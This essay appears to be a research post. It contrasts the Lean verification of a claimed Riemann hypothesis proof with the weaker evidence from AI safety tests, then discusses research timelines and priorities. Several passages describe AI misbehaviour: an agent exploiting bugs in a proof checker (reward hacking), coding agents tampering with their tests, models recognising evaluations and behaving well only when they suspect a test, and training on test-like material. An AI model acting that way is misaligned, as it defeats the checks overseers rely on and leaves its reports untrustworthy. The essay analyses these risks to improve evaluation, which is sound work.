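Mathematicians have traditionally checked a claimed proof by reading it, which can take years and sometimes fails. If the proof is written in Lean, a computer can check it. No test of an AI system gives comparable assurance.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the same day as the unforced Navier–Stokes proof, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, or 250,000 pages according to *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026). Nobody could have read that in a day, yet on 21 November the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean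 and Mathlib communities, 2026). Two organisations that support the software endorsed the announcement.

Checking a major proof usually takes months, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. In 1998 Thomas Hales proved how densely equal spheres can fill space, the last part of Hilbert's problem 18, but the full formal verification took another two decades, according to the Simons Foundation. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates the human labour at about 20 work-years.

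The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For $s$ greater than 1, this is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots,$$

and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except $s=1$, where it becomes infinite. The function is zero at $-2$, $-4$, $-6$ and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Mathlib's version is one short definition, which Sutherland (2026) reproduces in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In ordinary notation, it requires that for every complex number $s$,

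$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq -2,-4,-6,\dots,\quad s\neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

The zeta function has no value at $s=1$, but a function in Lean must have a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns one to $\zeta(1)$. If that value had been zero, the statement would have been false without the condition $s\neq 1$, for a reason that has nothing to do with prime numbers.

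Lean turns a proof into a long series of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. If the kernel works properly and nobody has added an extra assumption, this check shows that the formal theorem is true, but it can't show that the theorem is the one its author announced, because that depends on what people meant.

A blog post by a Lean expert, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), recommends asking four questions about any proof checked in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four.

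| Question | What people did for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Experts in Lean and number theory vetted Mathlib's definition |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported file |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | They used two independent programs to compare the theorem with a separate file that contained only the statement |
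| Is the proof valid? | They ran Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers on the exported file |

Only the first question needs a person's judgement, and it is easy to get wrong. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n\ge 3$, $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$". Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so this statement is false. It would still compile, but nobody could prove it. The opposite mistake, a statement that is accidentally too easy, is more dangerous because it can be proved, as with the vacuous translation of the Hodge conjecture.

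Sometimes the Lean code is sound but proves something other than the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-generated mathematics, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code did not state the main theorem. For example, one paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

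A formal statement can also be too long to check easily. The AI company Axiom recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena says that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully, and that the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. That is reasonable evidence, since a wrong definition will often make a theorem false, but it would be better to judge the statement before seeing the proof.

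The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis came out of a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well over a year before Alpöge's announcement, so Alpöge could not have adjusted the wording to suit the proof. Anyone who offers a prize for a theorem can prevent this too by having someone other than the likely solvers write the formal statement and publishing it in advance.

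### Checking the checkers

The checking software might itself have had a bug. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people found several in the Lean kernel and in other checkers. Some people began to worry that an AI agent asked for a difficult proof might look for such a bug instead. This would be reward hacking, with the kernel as the scoring program. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, considers the worry theoretical so far, having never seen an agent try this without being asked.

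Breitner nevertheless wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound. The people checking the Riemann proof also used checkers by different authors in different programming languages, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. They ran these on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute code, in case the original files contained something malicious.

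Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of such checks on the first day. One checker reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two other checkers returned no result because they did not support one construction in the proof. Sutherland listed these results beside the successes, explained why they were not rejections, and gave the commands so that anyone with about 100 GB of memory could repeat the checks.

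Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of the proof on computers at the University of Waterloo, including a search for any unproved assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof with the same theorem statements. Its most compact version, about 76,000 lines long, also passed. By then mathematicians did not have to take Anthropic's word for anything that affected whether the theorem was true.

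### Correct but not yet accepted

On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute said that getting from the announcement to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It did not question the formal proof. It acknowledged that the prize rules were written when formal verification was much less developed, but said that their principles, which concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, still hold. Forshaw reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said it had not decided whether to award the prize.

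So even in mathematics, a solution can be correct before people accept it. By 22 November, Michael Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page explanation of the proof with help from three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses, none of which the draft fully proves. The complete argument is in the Lean code, but readers of the draft cannot yet follow it from beginning to end.

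Whether the delay matters depends on what someone wants from the proof. Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all now hold without the "if", whether or not anyone understands why. But a mathematician who hopes to adapt Alpöge's method to another problem has to wait for a better explanation.

People judging an alignment method have a stronger reason than mathematicians to want an explanation of why a solution works. A training method that works for unknown reasons may stop working on the next model, and without an explanation it is hard to predict when that will happen.

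### Accepted proofs that were wrong

Hilbert's list contains two cautionary examples of what can happen when people rely on reading alone. Problem 21 is about systems of linear differential equations

$$\frac{d\Psi}{dz} = A(z)\,\Psi,$$

where $A(z)$ is a matrix that becomes infinite at certain points $a_1,\dots,a_n$ of the complex plane. If we follow a solution around one of these points and back to where we started, it may return multiplied by a fixed matrix. Hilbert asked for a proof that, for any choice of points and any consistent set of such matrices, some system of this kind produces them.

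The answer depends on which systems count, as Bothner (2020) explains in *On the origins of Riemann-Hilbert problems in mathematics*. One reading requires only that solutions grow no faster than some power of the distance as they approach a special point. Josip Plemelj proved in 1908 that such a system always exists. Another reading requires a Fuchsian system, for which

$$A(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{B_i}{z-a_i}$$

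with constant matrices $B_i$. Mathematicians thought that Plemelj had settled this version as well, and went on thinking so for 75 years. Then Kohn, and separately Arnold and Ilyashenko, found a serious gap in the argument. In 1989 Andrei Bolibrukh showed that the required Fuchsian system does not always exist. Hilbert's own wording had contributed to the confusion, because it did not clearly separate the two readings.

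The other example comes from the second part of problem 16. Take a point moving in the plane according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=P(x,y),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=Q(x,y),$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are polynomials. A limit cycle is a closed path with no other closed paths right beside it, so that nearby paths spiral towards it or away from it. Hilbert wanted to know how many limit cycles there can be for polynomials of a given degree. In 1923 Henri Dulac published a proof of something weaker, that any one such system has only finitely many. Ilyashenko discovered the gap in it in 1981, according to *Limit cycles of planar vector fields* (2018).

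Dulac started a path at distance $x$ from a loop, followed it once around, and recorded the distance $f(x)$ at which it returned. A closed path comes back to where it began, so it corresponds to a solution of $f(x)=x$. Dulac described $f$ near the loop by a series. Yeung (2024) explains in *On the monograph "Finiteness Theorems for limit cycles"* that Dulac assumed that if the series is just $x$, the function must be $x$ too.

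That isn't true of functions in general. As $x$ falls to zero, $e^{-1/x}$ shrinks faster than any power of $x$, so it contributes nothing to the series. The function

$$f(x) = x + e^{-1/x}\sin(1/x)$$

therefore has the same series as $x$. But it equals $x$ only where $\sin(1/x)=0$, which happens at infinitely many separate points close to zero. If a polynomial system could produce a function like this, it would have infinitely many limit cycles, and Dulac's argument would not have noticed them.

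Jean Écalle and Ilyashenko independently published much longer replacement proofs in the early 1990s. In 2021 Ilyashenko told a conference that he had found a flaw in his own proof. Yeung then found another, and showed that completing the argument would require overcoming further difficulties. Nobody has refuted Écalle's proof, but when Yeung wrote, other specialists had not managed to work it out in full detail. The theorem, which Dulac seemed to have proved in 1923, was therefore in some doubt a century later.

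OpenAI's October release includes a paper on a stronger result, that for each degree a single finite bound covers every system. The paper cites Yeung's work and tries to repair Ilyashenko's argument, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026). The proof gives no way to calculate the bound, so it doesn't provide the number Hilbert wanted.

Formalizing the proofs in Lean would have exposed both of the original mistakes, one in Plemelj's argument for Fuchsian systems and the other in Dulac's step from the series to the function. Anyone who stated problem 21 in Lean would also have had to choose one of its two readings.

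### What a mistaken solution costs

Plemelj's mistake seems to have done little harm. He had turned the problem into one about integral equations, and that technique grew into methods that mathematicians and physicists still use. Those methods do not depend on the false theorem.

The proofs by Dulac's successors did more harm than his. Yeung thinks that having two independent proofs made the question look settled, which blocked nearly all further work on it and left some good partial results with too little attention. This is a real loss, but researchers could make up for it by returning to the problem, since they had nothing else to undo.

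An error in a deployed AI system could do much more harm. Suppose a developer accepts a faulty method for preventing reward hacking and uses it to train a model with millions of users. Every copy of the model has the same fault, and people act on its output before anyone discovers the problem. The developer could perhaps withdraw the model within a day, but that won't recover leaked data or reverse a bad medical decision. If the model has also helped train or test its successors, the fault may have spread to systems that nobody thinks to recheck.

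Most faults will probably do less harm than this. A model that sometimes deletes the wrong file is a nuisance, and regular backups limit the damage. But a list's judges have to decide how much checking is enough before they know which kind of fault they have missed. No one found the gap in Dulac's proof for 58 years, and the error injured no one in that time, but an AI developer can't count on a missed fault being as harmless.

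Developers could easily copy mathematicians' habit of stating their assumptions. Mathematicians who assumed the Riemann hypothesis in hundreds of results said so openly, so everyone knew which results would fail if it turned out to be false. A developer could write that a system is safe for a certain use *if* a particular training method works on models of that size. When someone finds a flaw in the method, the developer can then see at once which systems to reconsider.

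### What clean tests can establish

Long before Alpöge's proof, computers had located trillions of zeros of the zeta function, all where Riemann expected them. Mathematicians found this encouraging but kept looking for a proof. Most evidence that an AI system is safe also comes from checking individual cases, but the cases are far fewer and much less uniform.

Suppose evaluators give a system 10,000 independent tests and see no failures. Ruling out a failure rate of $p$ with 95% confidence takes about $3/p$ tests without a failure, so they can conclude that the rate is no higher than about $3/10{,}000$, or 0.03%. If people then use the system a billion times, a rate of 0.03% would mean 300,000 failures. The actual number could be much lower, even zero, but the tests cannot rule out 300,000. Lowering that limit to 300 would take about ten million tests without a failure.

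Small changes to the assumptions can make the limit much worse.

| Evidence from 10,000 tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| No failures, all tests independent | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| One failure, all tests independent | 0.047% | 470,000 |
| No failures, but only 100 different scenarios, each in 100 wordings that make no difference | 3% | 30 million |
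| No failures, but 1% of real use is of a kind that the tests leave out | 1.03% | 10.3 million |

The third row matters because rewording a small test set is an easy way to produce a large one. The wording usually makes some difference, so the right figure would lie between those in the first and third rows. The fourth row gives the worst case for the untested 1%, since the tests provide no direct evidence about it.

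Real use nearly always differs from the tests. People hold longer conversations than the evaluators did, attach unusual files, and use the system for new tasks after its release. Some also look for failures. An attacker who finds the one request in a million that defeats a safeguard can send it as often as they like and share it with others, so a low average failure rate offers little protection.

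Evaluators can concentrate their tests on the situations where they most expect the system to fail. Passing these tests is stronger evidence that the system will handle the worst cases than passing the same number of ordinary tests. But the results don't give a simple estimate of how often the system will fail in everyday use, so a careful evaluator will want both kinds of test.

### Models that suspect a test

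Tests are also less informative if the system can recognise them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by UK AISI in December 2026, includes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This problem cannot arise in a computer search for zeros of the zeta function.

The 96% figure doesn't show that the model was only pretending to behave well. The model may have acted as it would have anyway, but a good score would look the same in either case.

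A pessimistic calculation shows how much could be at stake. Imagine that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 96% of 10,000 clean tests. Only the other 400 tell us anything about its behaviour when it is unsuspecting, and 400 clean tests give a limit of about 0.75%. Let $r$ be the failure rate when the model suspects nothing, and $u$ the share of real uses in which it suspects a test. Its failure rate in real use is then

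$$(1-u)\,r.$$

If real users never arouse its suspicion, $u=0$ and the limit is 0.75%, or 7.5 million failures in a billion uses. If it is as suspicious of real users as of evaluators, $u=0.96$ and the limit falls back to 0.03%. The limit therefore depends on how much its suspicion differs between tests and real use, and evaluators should try to measure suspicion in both.

A model may recognise a test because the scenario is artificial. For example, an email that reveals an engineer's secret looks planted if the model is certain to find it. The model may also have learned about tests from the public text it was trained on, which can include papers that describe an evaluation, discussions of how earlier models did, and sometimes the test questions themselves. The experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues suggests that this could raise safety scores even if nobody intended it.

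Sutherland could therefore publish every file and command without weakening the check, and the more people who repeated it, the better. But someone who evaluates an AI model and publishes every test case may spoil the test for the next model. Keeping the cases secret avoids this but makes it hard for outsiders to judge the test. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and results, and let a few independent reviewers inspect the cases in private.

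### Training on the test

A high score can mislead even if the model doesn't suspect it is being tested, because the developer may have trained it on material very similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models and a test of fictional dilemmas. When they trained a model on cases like those in the test, its score improved, but it did no better on separate audits.

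Other kinds of training carried over to more situations. Teaching a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Models also improved after training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems that behave well.

These experiments give some reason for optimism, since they suggest that a model can learn more than how to pass one test. They also show why a score is hard to interpret on its own. Two developers could report similar improvements even if only one developer's model behaves better outside the test. A claimed solution therefore deserves less credit the more closely its training resembled the test.

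### Evidence besides test scores

However, evaluators don't have to rely on scores. An auditor can follow up on odd behaviour, try situations that the developer never considered, and change approach when the model seems to have detected a pattern. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, it was the audits that exposed the weakness of training on the test.

Interpretability research might supply another kind of evidence. Researchers can look for internal activity that occurs when a model suspects it is being tested, suppress that activity, and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, its original score was too high. If its behaviour doesn't change, that is some evidence that the suspicion made no difference, although the researchers may have suppressed the wrong activity.

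An extra method adds less if it fails for the same reasons as the others. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of serious faults. Together they miss only 1% if their misses are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same faults. Ten benchmarks are not much better than one if the model recognises them all equally easily as tests. An audit and a study of the model's internals probably share fewer weaknesses, though training the model to satisfy both could make both less reliable.

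The same reasoning led mathematicians to run several Lean checkers on the Riemann proof. Each of those programs could check the entire proof, whereas every method for examining an AI system covers only part of what the system might do. Someone has to weigh the results against one another, and well-informed people may weigh them differently.

Outsiders also need the developer's cooperation. Rubinstein and Sutherland could download everything they needed, but people outside a company usually can't inspect the internals or training data of its best model. A problem list could make that access a condition for marking an entry as solved. An independent team would choose its own tests after the developer finished training, so that nobody could have trained the model to pass them.

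## Setting dates and an order of work

A theorem has about the same value whenever someone proves it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 1960 would have let mathematicians remove that assumption from many results, but the wait has done no lasting damage. A method for making an AI system safe, however, is worth most if it exists before the systems that need it. If it comes two years after a serious accident, it can help only with later systems.

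Mathematical lists give little guidance on timing. Hilbert set no dates or order of priority for his 23 problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute describes its prize problems as a focus for a struggle "across generations and cultures". After OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the institute called its process for judging solutions "deliberately unhurried".

Different entries on an alignment list have different deadlines. People already use coding agents that tamper with their tests, so a remedy for that is overdue, and each month of delay does some harm. A way to supervise AI systems that do alignment research is needed by the time companies start to rely on them. It would be much less useful afterwards, because faulty research might already have shaped the next models. An editor could record the event ("before any company relies on AI for its alignment research") and estimate its date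 separately, so that only the estimate has to change when forecasts do. Developers need time to test a method and build it into training, so researchers have to finish some time before the event.

### Two forecasts of different events

Two well-known forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are more than 20 years apart. The earlier comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. The later is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records.

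| | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| When people made it | November 2026 | April–May 2026 |
| Event | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | A system on the market beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour |
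| Date | Probably 2027 | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |
| Condition | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Most of the panel agrees, before 2100, that the event has happened |

These dates can't be compared directly, because both forecasts could be right. AI systems could take over AI research in 2027 but remain worse than good lawyers or accountants, or too expensive, for many years. A company might also keep the systems that do its AI research to itself, in which case no system on the market would meet the second definition.

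The condition in the last row also makes 2050 easy to misread. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100, so the experts' overall chance for 2050 is closer to 40% (half of 80%) than to 50%. This figure is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

However, the definitions don't explain the whole gap. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That requires more ability than the panel's definition does, though it has no limit on cost. The panel's experts put only a 25% chance on their event by 2039, even assuming that it happens this century. Events between the two forecasts may explain some of the difference. The survey closed in May, before AI had settled any Millennium Prize Problem and before the report that most influenced Lifland and colleagues. In that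 report, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But people who have seen the same evidence still disagree.

Setting dates for an alignment list requires choosing which event to date. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years after the forecast. When a critic complained that such thresholds are hard to measure, Ord replied that even with a precise milestone, people would still have to forecast how it relates to the deadline for solving alignment. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he could not rule out that this deadline would arrive within nine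 months.

### A 3-year project and a 10-year project

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of forecast matters. Let $m$ be the median wait for the deadline, in years, and suppose that the chance that it has not yet come after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/m}.$$

This gives the deadline the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't arrived already. That chance is about 29% if $m=2$ and 3% if $m=24$. We can now compare a project that takes 3 years with one that takes 10.

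| Median wait | 3-year project finishes in time | 10-year project finishes in time | How much more the 10-year result must be worth to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 35% | 3% | 11.3 times |
| 12 years | 84% | 56% | 1.5 times |
| 24 years | 92% | 75% | 1.2 times |

The three waits roughly match the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, Ord and the experts on the panel, if we treat each of their milestones as the deadline. The last column is $S(3)/S(10)$, which equals $2^{7/m}$.

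Suppose a funder values the result of the 3-year project at 1 and the foundation that the 10-year project would lay at 3. With a median wait of 2 years, the short project is worth 0.35 on average and the long one 0.09. With a median wait of 24 years, they are worth 0.92 and 2.25. The ranking changes when the median wait $m$ is about 4.4 years. Two funders could therefore agree about the quality of both projects and still rank them differently because they expect different waits.

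A funder who isn't sure which forecast to believe can average each project's chances of finishing in time across the forecasts. With equal weight on waits of 2 and 24 years, the short project has a 64% chance of finishing in time and the long one has a 39% chance. The long project is worth 1.17 and the short one 0.64. The long project stays ahead until the funder puts more than about 84% of the weight on the 2-year wait, because it does so well under a late deadline that even a modest chance of one is enough to justify it.

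Averaging the dates instead would be a mistake. A single median wait of 13 years would give the two projects chances of 85% and 59%, which is too optimistic about both. Ord also objects to planning around one date, because this rules out both preparing for an early deadline and taking advantage of a late one.

A funder who gives the two forecasts equal weight probably should not spend everything on 10-year projects. The first team to work on a neglected problem often achieves more than the tenth, so a mixture of short and long projects may well do better than either alone. Results may also be worth more if the deadline is early, because people will have had less time to prepare in other ways. If a result that beats an early deadline is worth about five times as much as one that beats a late deadline, the two projects in the example have the same expected value.

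One reply to *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that most people should concentrate on early deadlines. Its author thinks that early deadlines are riskier and that it is easier to plan for a world much like today's. The author also expects work aimed at an early deadline to be useful under a late one more often than the reverse. Ord agrees that governments and academics should do more to prepare for an early deadline, but suspects that people already working on AI risk may have gone too far in that direction.

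The formula probably understates the chances of long projects somewhat. With $m=12$, it gives an 80% chance that the deadline is between about 2 and 40 years away, whereas Ord's range extends to 100 years. His estimates for medium-length projects are close to the formula's, though. He thinks a book takes about five years to have a real impact and that the chance of transformative AI arriving first is about one in five, so the project keeps about 80% of its value, compared with 75% under the formula.

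### What to start first

Some research takes a long time however many people work on it. *A note about differential technological development*, a post about which kinds of AI research to advance first, illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning an AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in 5-year pieces that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, and adding staff would not speed them up. If advanced AI is 26 years away, there is just time to finish the slow pieces. Research that brings advanced AI two years closer would then be disastrous, even if it completed all of the other 900 person-years.

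The post's author expects theory to contain more of the slow work, because researchers may need to find the right concepts before anyone can build on them. By contrast, many people can observe current models at the same time. This is a good reason to start theoretical problems early, although one commenter pointed out that people often can't tell which work is slow until they have tried some of the quick work. The 25-year timescale assumes a human pace, and AI researchers might work much faster.

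A human team cannot finish a 25-year problem if the deadline is two years away. Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that it may still be worth starting, because people could later hand a half-developed theory to AIs that do research. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations, the kind of theory on the MIRI agenda, and less to interpretability, which is more likely to be useful soon.

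The earlier example can include this possibility. Suppose that when the deadline comes first, AI systems can recover a fraction $h$ of an unfinished project's value. With a 2-year median wait, the long and short projects are worth the same when

$$3\,(0.031 + 0.969h) = 0.354 + 0.646h,$$

which gives $h \approx 0.12$. So even a small chance of a successful handover makes a big difference to the long project, which was otherwise worth about a quarter as much as the short one.

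Commenters on Nesov's post doubted that $h$ would be large. One guessed that short timelines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. If $h$ is 0.1, the short project stays slightly ahead, at 0.42 to 0.38. The same commenter worried that a flawed theory might lead AI researchers in the wrong direction, and noted that the argument is suspiciously convenient for people who already do this research. Another commenter argued that AI companies might keep most of their computing power for their own projects, in which case outside researchers would need the companies' support before any handover could happen.

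Methods for checking AI systems' work have to come first, because nobody can safely hand alignment research over to these systems without some way to tell whether they are doing it honestly and well. Projects that need a lot of programming but few new ideas can more easily wait, since AI may soon make the programming much less work. Theory comes somewhere in between. Researchers can start it now and write down their definitions and failed attempts clearly enough for someone else to continue.

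Specific research may also be worth more if it is done later, when people know more about the systems and dangers they will face. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord called the difficulty of knowing this in advance nearsightedness. A survey of experts at the time gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Ord thought that specific research done then might be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later, and that training people or building up the field could be worth ten times as much. Much the same advice could still suit anyone who accepts a date near 2050, but someone who expects the deadline in two years should already be doing most of the specific work.

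A long project is also less of a gamble if it produces something useful along the way. Suppose that, of the 10-year project's total value of 3, it delivers 0.5 after three years and the rest at the end. With a 2-year median wait and no handover, its average value rises from 0.09 to

$$0.5\times 0.354 + 2.5\times 0.031 \approx 0.25.$$

A long project that delivers an early result is worth less than a short project if the deadline comes early, but the funder gives up almost nothing if the deadline is late. An entry on scalable oversight, for example, could ask for a tested method for today's coding agents by a certain date, with a general theory to follow. The early result has to be usable by itself, because a progress report delivered on time would not protect anyone.

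### Neglected problems and shallow ones

Importance alone does not attract people to a problem. *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, May 2026) reported that hardly anyone was working on the Riemann hypothesis, despite its fame and the $1 million prize. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told Howlett that "nothing is happening" and that he did not expect anything to happen. James Maynard of Oxford said he had no good idea how to begin. Six months later, Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the hypothesis.

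Mathematicians with no plausible first step on the Riemann hypothesis could reasonably work on something else, because the problem could wait. Researchers could easily neglect an important alignment problem for the same reason, but that delay might do harm. Funders should check how many people are working on each listed problem, and shouldn't assume that publishing it or offering a prize will attract enough researchers. Paying people to look for a first step may help, even if most of them find nothing.

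Deadlines could make this neglect worse, because they favour problems that someone already knows how to approach. Researchers with two years to show results may choose a benchmark they can improve over a question they don't understand. This is a serious objection to ranking entries by date alone. A funder can partly answer it by estimating how much each result would be worth, as in the example, so that an unimportant problem gets no credit for being quick to solve. Such estimates are often poor for new theory, so it would be sensible to set aside some of the budget for work that won't produce early results.

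Short deadlines may not favour short projects. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues that someone who expects a catastrophe soon, and thinks no quick approach can prevent it, should work on a longer project despite the small chance of finishing it. The conclusion follows, but few people can be that confident that every quick approach will fail. Ord's rough guess is that, after allowing for an uncertain deadline, people whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

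### Forecasts that missed

Forecasters have made large mistakes in both directions, which might seem a good reason to leave dates off a list. The *AI 2027* scenario, for example, was too fast, at least for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the measures they had given numbers for was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they had raised to about 75% by July.

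Other forecasts were too slow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially to solve one, by 2040. It happened ten months after the report came out. The early date doesn't refute a 60% forecast, but most of the experts probably didn't expect it so soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey also asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, and METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

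The same people have changed direction more than once. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project pushed their dates back during 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely changed. The sharp revision to 2027 came less than three months later. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate implied.

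That estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3, and Lifland and colleagues warned that their quickly written analysis might contain errors. A funder who reorganised a whole programme each time such an estimate was revised would waste a lot of work.

But leaving out dates doesn't avoid the problem, because ranking projects only by their value when finished gives the same answer as making $m$ infinitely large in the formula, which means assuming the deadline will never come. Ord compares officials who choose whichever credible forecast they like best to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. A list-maker can rank the entries separately for early, middle and late deadlines, and publish all three rankings with the forecasts behind them. Entries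 that rank highly in every case are safe choices. For the others, readers can see which forecast they would have to believe to choose them.

### A pause would move the deadline

The funder can only estimate $m$, but governments and companies could change it. Lifland and colleagues call for the industry to pause, or at least substantially slow, development of the most advanced AI, ideally followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. The AI Futures Project (2026) had published its plan *AI 2040: Plan A* in July and proposals for American regulation in August.

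If a pause is the best hope, perhaps researchers should work on getting one instead of trying to solve listed problems before a deadline. A commenter on Ord's essay thinks too much effort goes into solving alignment compared with gaining more time, because a shorter deadline makes a solution less likely and so makes alignment research look less worthwhile. This argument about how to divide money between research and policy could well be right. But a pause would be of limited use if nobody worked on alignment during it, so someone would still need a list and an order of work.

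The example shows how a pause would change that order. Suppose that it starts now, lasts five years and holds everywhere, and that afterwards the deadline has the same 2-year median wait as before. The 3-year project is then certain to finish in time. The 10-year project has to survive five risky years instead of ten, so its chance rises from 3% to

$$2^{-5/2} \approx 18\%.$$

The short project still comes out ahead, since three times 18% is only about 0.53. The pause would have to last about seven years for the long project to overtake the short one. If development stopped until someone solved alignment, as MIRI wants, slow research would be at no disadvantage, provided the pause held.

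Nobody knows whether a pause will happen, but a list-maker can assign it a probability. Even a 10% chance of a seven-year pause would double the 10-year project's chance of finishing in time, from about 3% to 6%. A pause might gain less time than its length suggests, because chips and research ideas could keep improving in the meantime, so that development would go faster once it resumed.

The order of research can also affect the deadline directly. In the toy model with 25-year pieces, some alignment research did harm because it also made AI more capable, which took two years off the 26 that remained. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, and one commenter thought that other effects of the research would usually matter more. Still, a funder who expects a project to speed up AI development should consider that it leaves less time for every other project on the list.

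## Dividing one goal into separate problems

Mathematicians can solve Hilbert's problems one at a time, and each solution keeps its full value even if the other problems remain unsolved. Dehn's solution of the third problem did not depend on anyone solving the other 22, and solving all 23 would not complete mathematics. The problems on an alignment list are usually parts of one goal, such as building very capable AI systems without a catastrophe. If developers solve all but one, and the remaining problem can cause a catastrophe by itself, the other solutions may achieve very little.

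### Additive and joint goals

Suppose a list has ten equally valuable problems. If the goal is additive, meaning that each solution is worth having by itself, then solving nine gives 90% of the value. A joint goal needs ten conditions to hold at once. If each holds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that they all hold is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

To raise that to 90%, each condition would need a probability of about 99%.

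A funder should also spend money differently on the two kinds of goal. If a joint goal has nine conditions that each have a 90% chance of being met and one that has a 10% chance, its overall chance is 3.9%. Raising the weak condition to 20% doubles this to 7.7%, while making one of the strong conditions certain raises it only to 4.3%. With an additive goal, the two improvements would be worth the same. The weakest condition may also be the hardest to improve, so a funder still has to consider the cost of progress.

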